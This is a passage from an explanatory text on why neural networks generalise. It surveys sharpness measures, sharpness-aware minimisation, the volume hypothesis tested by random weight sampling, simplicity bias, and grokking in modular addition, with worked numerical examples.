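The objection shows that sharpness, measured in these ways, isn't sufficient to cause poor generalisation. Sharpness could still correlate with poor generalisation among the networks that training produces, since ordinary training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily.

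One reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling can't change. *Adaptive sharpness* lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. In the two-weight example, the first weight at (10, 0.1) can then move a hundred times as far as the second. Scaling the changes this way multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to, which turns every entry into 2 at both minima, so the largest eigenvalue is 4 for both. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove the general case in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Rescaling the weights rescales the allowed changes by the same factors, so those changes reach exactly the same set of functions.

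Other changes can still distort adaptive sharpness. For example, scaling up the outputs of a classifier with no training errors lowers both its loss and its adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the outputs by their spread.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that one popular estimate of *relative flatness*, another rescaling-invariant measure, can be made arbitrarily large without changing a classifier's predictions. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as 101, 102 and 103. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class therefore changes no prediction, but it can increase the estimate without limit. Subtracting the average of the classes' weight vectors from each one removes the problem.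 Researchers had used the estimate to test whether flatness matters in grokking, a jump in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima generalise better, training could look for them directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which tries to minimise the highest loss within a ball of radius ρ around the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Searching the whole ball at every step would take too much computation, so each SAM update uses an approximation:

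1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take a normal downhill step using the second gradient.

In the two-weight example, consider the weights (2, 0.6), whose product is 1.2. The gradient there is (0.24, 0.80). With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move leads to about (2.01, 0.65), where the gradient is about (0.40, 1.23). SAM subtracts a multiple of this second gradient from (2, 0.6). The resulting step is larger than an ordinary one and reduces the first weight by slightly more relative to the second. Ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, whereas SAM shrinks this difference. The weights therefore drift along the valley towards its flattest point, (1, 1).

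Each SAM update needs two gradients, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data and kept its better score. SAM still had lower test error in every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 setting they tried. For a wide residual network with heavy data augmentation, SAM reduced the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. These figures are averages over five runs, and the differences are well outside the reported uncertainty. SAM also made training more robust to wrong labels, about as much as methods designed for that purpose.

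The gains are good evidence that SAM works on these image tasks, but weaker evidence for the flatness theory, because SAM may also change training in other ways. In the two-weight example, SAM only moves between weight settings that compute the same function, so flattening can't improve the predictions. To lower test error in a real network, SAM has to find a different function.

### Does sharpness predict test error?

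In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested how well more than 40 proposed measures predict generalisation, using a large collection of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), measures of sharpness predicted it best. Dziugaite and colleagues criticised the method because a measure can correlate well with generalisation on average over many training settings and still fail badly in some of them.

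Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on larger, more modern networks. One set was 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and other regularisation. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with higher adaptive sharpness also had higher test error. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if this always held and −1 if it never did, was close to zero or negative.

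Across their experiments, which also covered fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. The edge of stability may explain this, because the learning rate limits how sharp a solution can be. If a higher learning rate improves test accuracy on a task, flatter networks will do better on it even if flatness contributes nothing. The correlation will reverse on tasks where a higher learning rate lowers accuracy.

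They also concluded from a simple model that different definitions of sharpness can show opposite trends, and that the right one depends on the data. For example, in the linear model from the previous section, the weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) both fit the single training example, x = (1, 2) with answer 5. The Hessian of the squared error is the same for every choice of weights, with a largest eigenvalue of 10, so the two solutions are equally sharp by the ordinary definition. For adaptive sharpness, the corresponding eigenvalue is 34 for (1, 2) and 26 for (3, 1). The solution (3, 1) is therefore flatter by this measure, but gradient descent from zero finds (1, 2). The training example doesn't show which solution will predict better.

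Some researchers are still looking for a better measure. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that sharpness should measure how uneven the eigenvalues are. They divide the eigenvalues for one layer by their sum and compute the *Rényi entropy* of these shares, which is highest when all are equal. Their sharpness measure is the negative of this entropy. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 get the same score as 800, 100 and 100. The score therefore ignores how steep the minimum is overall, which is a considerable departure from the original idea of flatness. The paper reports a strong and consistent correlation with generalisation, but the earlier work on CIFAR-10 did too, and its result didn't carry over to the ImageNet transformers. Another measure, the local learning coefficient, is based on how fast the volume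 of low-loss weights shrinks near a solution, rather than on curvature.

### Flatness and unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument that flat minima help on out-of-distribution data treats a change in the inputs as a small sideways shift of the loss landscape. After such a shift, weights in a wide valley still have low loss, while weights in a narrow one may not.

The best-known method built on this argument is SWAD (Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely), which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021. It averages weights from many points in training to help networks perform better on data from new domains. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) notes that Cha and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter minima and support this with pictures of the loss landscape. But averaging changes the function the network computes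 as well as the flatness, so an improvement from SWAD can't show on its own that flatness is responsible.

Direct comparisons are less favourable to flat minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested their networks on shifted versions of the data, and in several cases the sharper networks consistently had lower OOD error. In an earlier study on small datasets, Vedantam and colleagues found that sharpness didn't correlate well with OOD generalisation.

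The shift argument may fail because a change in the data needn't resemble a small random change in the weights. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has grass in the background. A network that relies on the grass could have a very flat training loss, because it could still detect the grass after small changes to its weights. Its loss on photographs of cows on a beach would be high however flat the minimum was.

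### Sharpness and the learned function

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complex the learned function is. When they tightened the boundary between the classes in artificial two-class problems, the minima became sharper, even though the networks could still classify new points perfectly. A tight boundary leaves less room for error in the weights, so a sharp minimum can mean that the task needs precision rather than that the network has memorised its data.

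They then compared image networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often generalised better and had better-calibrated confidence, but they reached sharper minima than the unregularised ones, even by measures that rescaling can't change. Among the unregularised networks, flatter minima were associated with smaller generalisation gaps. This pattern disappeared among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

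Complexity may not explain all of this. When a network fits its training set very confidently, its loss is near zero, and the derivatives of that loss shrink too. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop late in training for this reason. Plain networks could look flat partly because they are so confident about the training data.

It is surprising that SAM networks could be sharper, and other work finds the opposite. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analysed SAM near a perfect fit and derived an upper limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue:

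$$\lambda_{\max}\le\sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\,\eta^2}}$$

Here b is the batch size and Γ is a bound on the size of the gradient. With everything else fixed, doubling the radius ρ lowers the limit by about 21%, and doubling the step size η lowers it by about 37%. In 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a larger ρ generally went with a smaller top eigenvalue, as the formula predicts. This is compatible with the finding of Mason-Williams and colleagues, because they compared SAM with plain training using mainly rescaling-invariant measures, while Deng and Pang compared different radii using the raw Hessian. Deng and Pang also found that too large a radius can reduce test accuracy even as sharpness keeps falling.

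Theory gives further reasons to doubt that flatness explains SAM's success. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that in some two-layer networks, the flattest solutions can fail to generalise while SAM still generalises well. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) prove that flat minima can fail to generalise even for smooth convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In their constructions, the training loss is zero throughout a ball around the solution, but the loss on new data doesn't shrink as the training set grows. A sharp solution to the same problem generalises optimally. They also prove that SAM can end at a sharp minimum. These are worst cases designed for the proofs, so they don't show how often flatness fails in practice.

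*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) shows how SAM can change which features a model uses. The paper studies a linear model in which each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights. The model is trained on a single example, (1, 2), with a positive label. With gradient descent, it eventually relies almost entirely on the second feature, because that feature is larger. With a version of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount ρ, it can rely almost entirely on the first feature instead.

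The uphill move subtracts ρ from each positive weight, since smaller weights mean a higher loss here. If a weight starts above ρ, it is still positive after the move, and the update makes it grow. If it starts below ρ, the move makes it negative, and the update shrinks it towards zero. Suppose ρ = 1, both weights for the first feature start at 1.2, and both weights for the second start at 0.8. SAM then discards the second feature, which is the larger one, and relies on the first. On the new input (3, −2), the gradient descent solution gives a negative label and the SAM solution gives a positive label.

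The standard version of SAM, which moves a fixed total distance uphill, eventually favours the larger feature if its training loss goes to zero. Before that, the model can rely mainly on the smaller feature, so when training stops can determine which feature the model uses.

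## Sampling network weights at random

Small batches, large steps and SAM all steer training towards certain solutions. According to the *volume hypothesis*, training needs little steering, because weight settings that generalise well take up most of the volume of those that fit the training data. Almost any search that finds a good fit would then find one that generalises well. Wilson suggests a version of this idea, in which compressible solutions take up most of the volume of good weights.

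The most direct test is *guess-and-check*, in which a computer draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. The method uses no gradients, so the chance that it returns a particular function depends only on how much of the weight space computes that function.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or 1, and gives a positive label when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The computer draws b, w₁ and w₂ uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs, and they aren't equally likely:

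- Six labellings depend on one input or none, such as "always positive" or "positive when x₁ is 1". Each has a probability of 1/12.
- Eight labellings single out one of the four inputs, such as "positive only when both are 1". Each has a probability of 1/16.
- Two labellings depend on whether the inputs differ. No setting of the three numbers computes either of them, so their probability is zero.

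If we train the unit on three of the four inputs, all with positive labels, "always positive" and the labelling that makes the fourth input negative fit the examples equally well. Guess-and-check returns "always positive" with probability (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/16) = 4/7, or about 57%, because its volume is larger.

With more weights, such preferences can become enormous. If one region of low loss extends twice as far as another along a single weight, it has twice the volume. If it extends twice as far along each of 100 weights, it has 2¹⁰⁰ times the volume, or about 10³⁰. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give this as the basis of the hypothesis in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. With a million weights, extending just 1% further along each one multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³²¹. A kind of solution can also have a large total volume because it occupies many small regions.

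### Guess-and-check against gradient descent

Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested the choice of optimiser wasn't the main cause of its generalisation.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) then tried guess-and-check itself in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, using 2 to 32 training examples from two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Some settings of its weights fit all the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

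That comparison depends on how they grouped the networks. They normalised the weights, sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared the two methods within each bin. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most random fits have a higher loss.

The initial weights matter even more. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) points out that such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are tiny once the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the examples.

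Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained with SGD and 2,000 found by guess-and-check, all of which fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8%. When they scaled the initial weights to the size of each layer, which is standard practice, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. This change doesn't help guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class.

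They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fit all 16 images, and it improved almost all of them. So at this data size, the best solutions fill only a small part of the space of perfect fits, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

The same method can separate the effects of the optimiser from those of the architecture. Widening the network helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the gain to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and left SGD unchanged or worse, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

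A theoretical result agrees about width but not about depth. Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

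Guess-and-check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows. Labels chosen at random are all correct about once in 4.3 billion tries for 32 examples from two classes, and once in 10³⁰ tries for 30 examples from ten classes. Random networks can succeed more often than this when the true pattern is simple, but the number of tries they need still rises quickly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, avoided guessing by using a technique from molecular physics to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their tasks, most networks in the low-loss volume performed at least as well on test data as those trained with carefully tuned SGD. The journal version (2026) reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared when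 the network was wide enough.

So one method contradicts the volume hypothesis and another supports it. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so that volume becomes a count. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, far too many to list. They estimated the counts with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a random walk through the possible networks. Each combination of training and test accuracy is a cell, and the walk keeps an estimate of how many networks each cell contains:

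1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. If the new cell has a lower estimated count than the old one, move there. If its estimate is 1,000 times higher, move there with a probability of 1/1,000.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor, initially about 2.72, which makes later visits less likely.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the cells, replace the factor with its square root. Continue until it is very close to 1.

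An ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long in a cell with 1,000 times as many networks. Step 2 cancels this difference if the estimates are in the right proportion, so if the walk visits every cell about equally often, that is a sign the proportions are right. The longest run took 645 hours.

Guess-and-check would typically give the test accuracy that is most common among networks with perfect training accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with gradient descent's on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table shows how many percentage points higher gradient descent scored when it used the full training set at each step.

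| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead generally shrinks with more data, although it grew between 300 and 600 examples for the deeper MNIST network. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

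The gap may have shrunk partly because both methods became more accurate, which left less room for a difference. In the base MNIST network, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times as many with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%), so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the ratio of errors shrank.

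Data size may not fully explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues either. Their training sets had 40 to 2,500 examples, with only 250 for MNIST. With 300 MNIST examples, Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent 8 to 17 points ahead. The two groups also used different networks and estimated volume differently, and binary weights are unlike those of ordinary networks, so these differences could be the cause instead.

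### Measuring one basin

Another approach estimates a trained network's *basin volume*, the size of the region around its weights in which the training loss stays below a threshold. Starting at the trained weights, a researcher moves in a random direction and finds the distance r at which the loss crosses the threshold. For a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

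That average is hard to estimate from a sample. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much, so the longest distance in the sample determines almost the entire estimate.

Random directions also tend to miss the longest parts of the basin. Suppose the basin is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along half its axes and 10 units along the rest. A random direction typically reaches the boundary at about 1.4 units because it runs partly along the short axes. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of about 3.2. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, so a typical estimate is about 10³⁵² times too small.

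Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for this. They use Adam's running record of squared gradients to identify roughly which directions are flat. They also weight each region by the probability that random initialisation would land there, which avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues described.

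For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of randomly drawing weights that lie near the trained ones and behave almost identically is estimated at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This rules out guess-and-check as a way to find such a model, but such a small absolute probability doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative volumes of good and bad solutions.

To compare good and bad solutions, researchers have trained "poisoned" networks, which fit the ordinary training data but were also trained towards wrong answers on other images. Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned image network with 3.4 million weights had a smaller volume than a normal one. Fan and colleagues found the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning. These results can explain why ordinary training doesn't find such solutions, but poisoned networks are an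 easy comparison because researchers made them bad on purpose.

Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so they used the loss on the same 60 images to measure its basin and that of a network trained only on those 60. The network trained on 60 images had a much larger basin, although networks trained on 60 images scored only 67.5% on the test set and those trained on all the images scored 97.7%.

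Solutions that generalise very well exist in the loss landscape of the small dataset, but they are sharp there, and training finds solutions that have larger basins and generalise worse. As data are added, almost every basin shrinks. The basins of networks trained on little data shrink fastest, because those networks misclassify many of the new images and their loss soon passes the threshold. A solution that was relatively sharp on 60 images can then have one of the largest remaining basins.

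This supports the claim that training prefers large basins but counts against the claim that the flattest solution generalises best. When the dataset is small, a large basin may belong to a poor solution that the few examples haven't ruled out.

Results on two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating interleaved spirals, don't always fit this pattern. With enough data, training sometimes found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many of these small basins, with a large total volume. This is possible, but their method measures one basin at a time and can't count the others. They also used the simpler estimator that Scherlis and Belrose criticise, though their rankings on image tasks held up under several other distance measures.

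### Why random networks compute simple functions

Large volume can't guarantee good generalisation, because the weight space and training examples don't determine what data a network will be tested on. Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that the volume hypothesis is better seen as a consequence of *simplicity bias*, which here means a preference for functions with short descriptions.

They credit Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis with the central argument, published in 2019. Many weight settings compute the same function, and the number of settings varies enormously from one function to another. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, the proposed bound is roughly

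$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here K̃(f) is an approximate description length in bits, for example the size of the function's table of outputs after compression. The constants a and b don't depend on f. If a = 1, adding 20 bits to the description length lowers the maximum probability by a factor of about a million.

The formula sets only an upper limit, so simple functions can still be rare. "Positive when the inputs differ" has a short description, but the single unit at the start of this section can't compute it. If the unit is trained on three of the function's four labels and fits them all, it must get the fourth wrong. How simple a function is for a network therefore depends on the architecture as well as on description length.

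Simple functions can occupy large volumes of weight space because many of the weights don't need exact values. For instance, a network that ignores most of its inputs may still compute the same function after large changes to many of its weights, whereas one that treats every input as a special case needs many weights to have particular values.

This gives a natural choice for P(h) in Wilson's bound, the chance that random weights compute the function h. If one random network in a billion computes the function, and it fits 10,000 training examples perfectly, then with 95% probability its error is at most about 3.4%. Guess-and-check would need about a billion tries to find that function. A function that takes fewer tries to find has a tighter bound for the same number of examples.

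The bound on P(f) describes random draws, so applying it to gradient descent takes a further step. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves approximately like a *Bayesian sampler*, reaching each function that fits the data in proportion to its probability under random weights. Peleg and Hein object that the calculation requires infinitely wide networks. Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably isn't exact Bayesian sampling, partly because gradient descent narrows the spread of weights much faster along a basin's steep directions than along its flat ones. They propose a weaker version, in which a basin's volume affects how often training ends there but not where in the basin it ends.

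In a 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues tested the link between simplicity bias and generalisation using "chaotic" networks, in which each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. Random weights in these networks tend to give more complicated functions. According to Pakman and colleagues, making the networks chaotic weakened the simplicity bias and harmed generalisation. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation among ordinary networks because it changed the bias itself.

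Teney and colleagues (2024) found that random networks have a characteristic complexity, which is often low but depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation. In a 2025 follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, they replaced the ReLU with activation functions learned for particular tasks. For images, the best functions were close to standard ones. For some tables of data, regression problems and algorithmic tasks, functions that favoured more complexity worked better.

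*Spectral bias* is a related tendency of networks, during training, to fit slow, broad variations in the data before rapid ones. A network learning a rising curve with small ripples, for example, usually fits the overall rise first. The step-size calculation in the previous section shows how this can happen, because small steps remove errors more slowly where the curvature is low. If the curvature is 1 for the broad pattern and 0.01 for the ripples, 100 steps of size 0.1 remove more than 99.99% of the error in the broad pattern but less than 10% of the error in the ripples. In theoretical models of very wide networks, broad patterns generally do have larger curvatures.

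Stopping training early can therefore leave out rapid variations, which helps if they are noise and hurts if they are part of the true pattern. Guess-and-check doesn't learn slow variations before rapid ones, although the architecture may already make the functions it draws vary slowly.

### Architecture and initial weights

The architecture determines how much volume each function has in weight space, but gradient descent searches from one starting point and can miss a good solution that the architecture allows. Peleg and Hein saw this in their narrowest networks. When trained on 400 examples, these networks generalised well, and the weights they learned also fit any small subset of those examples. But when SGD had only a few examples to train on, it didn't find weights that generalised as well.

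Better initial weights can make up for some of the differences between architectures. Bencomo and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, used *meta-learning*, which trains on many related problems to find initial weights from which a network can learn a new problem quickly. They compared four architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on three kinds of task. Meta-learning greatly reduced, and sometimes removed, the differences in performance between architectures. The initial weights encoded what the training problems had in common, and so served part of the architecture's role. All four architectures generalised poorly to problems far from the training ones.

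## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

The sampling experiments compare solutions by accuracy or volume but do not show what the networks compute. For one small task, modular addition, researchers have worked out the learned algorithm from the weights and tracked how it developed during training.

*Modular addition* means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the *modulus*. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 70 = 33, because 130 − 97 = 33. All the sums fit in a table with 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 entries. A network trains on some entries and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60.

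### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables for many operations. Their most striking run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

The network trained on half of the table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its held-out accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become close to perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump *grokking*. A researcher who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would probably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

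The delay is longest when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rise almost together. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

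Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried. On the permutation table, it more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. But grokking also occurred in the million-step run, which used Adam without weight decay.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for modulus 113, or about 3,830 of its 12,769 entries. With weight decay, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

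The learned algorithm treats each number as an angle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the *frequency*, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/P. Adding P to a number adds k full turns, which leaves the direction unchanged, so adding angles automatically gives the remainder. The network carries this out in four steps:

1. Convert a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
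2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose the sum is 9 + 7, the modulus is 12 and k = 1, so that each unit adds 30°. The angles are 270° and 210°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and −0.5. The first formula gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the angle for 4. The answer 4 scores 1, while 3 and 5 each score 0.87 and 10 scores −1.

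The correct answer, 4, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so using more than one frequency helps. At k = 5, each number is worth 150°, which puts 3 and 5 almost opposite 4 on the circle, so they score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 more than the next-highest answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

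### Evidence from the weights

The first sign of this algorithm was that the network's weights and internal signals repeated in regular waves. Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the computation to test whether the network uses these waves to add, since the pattern alone wouldn't prove it.

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, carry the result to the output. Deleting these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss.

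Finally, they fitted the scores for all 113 answers to all 12,769 sums using only five cosine terms, one for each frequency, which explained 95% of the variance. Together these results are strong evidence that the network adds by rotation, at least for this task and size of network.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for early traces of it. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the training loss with the key frequencies removed. It is low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation algorithm.

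| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A *circuit* here is a part of the network's computation that does a particular job. The rotation circuit forms during the long period when the network doesn't seem to be improving. Held-out accuracy jumps later, during cleanup, as weight decay removes the memorising parts. The sum of squared weights falls during both circuit formation and cleanup, and fastest during cleanup.

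The measures change steadily in one direction, which counts against the suggestion that training moves at random among perfect fits until it finds a good one. However, Nanda and colleagues needed to know the final frequencies to calculate the measures. The measures explain a finished run, but the researchers say they can't yet predict when a new run will generalise.

### Why training abandons a perfect fit

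The memorising network already classifies every training example correctly, so it isn't obvious why further training should change it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit is more *efficient*, meaning it produces equally high scores for the correct answers with smaller weights. Raising those scores still reduces the training loss slightly, but weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Gradient descent can therefore lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the memorising one. The memorising circuit dominates at first only because the network learns it faster.

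Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. The simulation reproduced grokking when the first table was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the first table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

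The theory also predicts that dataset size affects which circuit a network learns. A circuit that can add handles another sum without changing, but a memorising circuit has to store it. Suppose the general circuit needs weights of total size 20 however many examples there are, while memorising needs 1 for every 50 examples. Memorising then needs smaller weights below 1,000 examples and larger weights above. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equal the *critical dataset size*. To test the assumption behind it, they trained networks on random labels to force memorisation. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that used the rotation algorithm did not.

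If this is right, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising when its training set is made small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was smaller than a threshold size, held-out accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*. Forgetting usually follows training on new data, but here the researchers only removed examples.

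The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, which the theory also predicts. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. Weight decay can therefore favour either generalisation or memorisation, depending on the amount of data.

Near the threshold, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended this way, including one with a held-out accuracy of 83%. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is.

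The critical size can vary for the same task, however. Networks that had already grokked kept held-out accuracy of about 70% with 800–1,000 examples, whereas one network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

### Grokking without weight decay or circuits

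A larger gap in this account is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda's networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, but the original division network grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent can have a similar effect to weight decay, but more slowly. One candidate is the drift towards a maximum-margin solution, which Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, though nobody has shown that it explains the division run.

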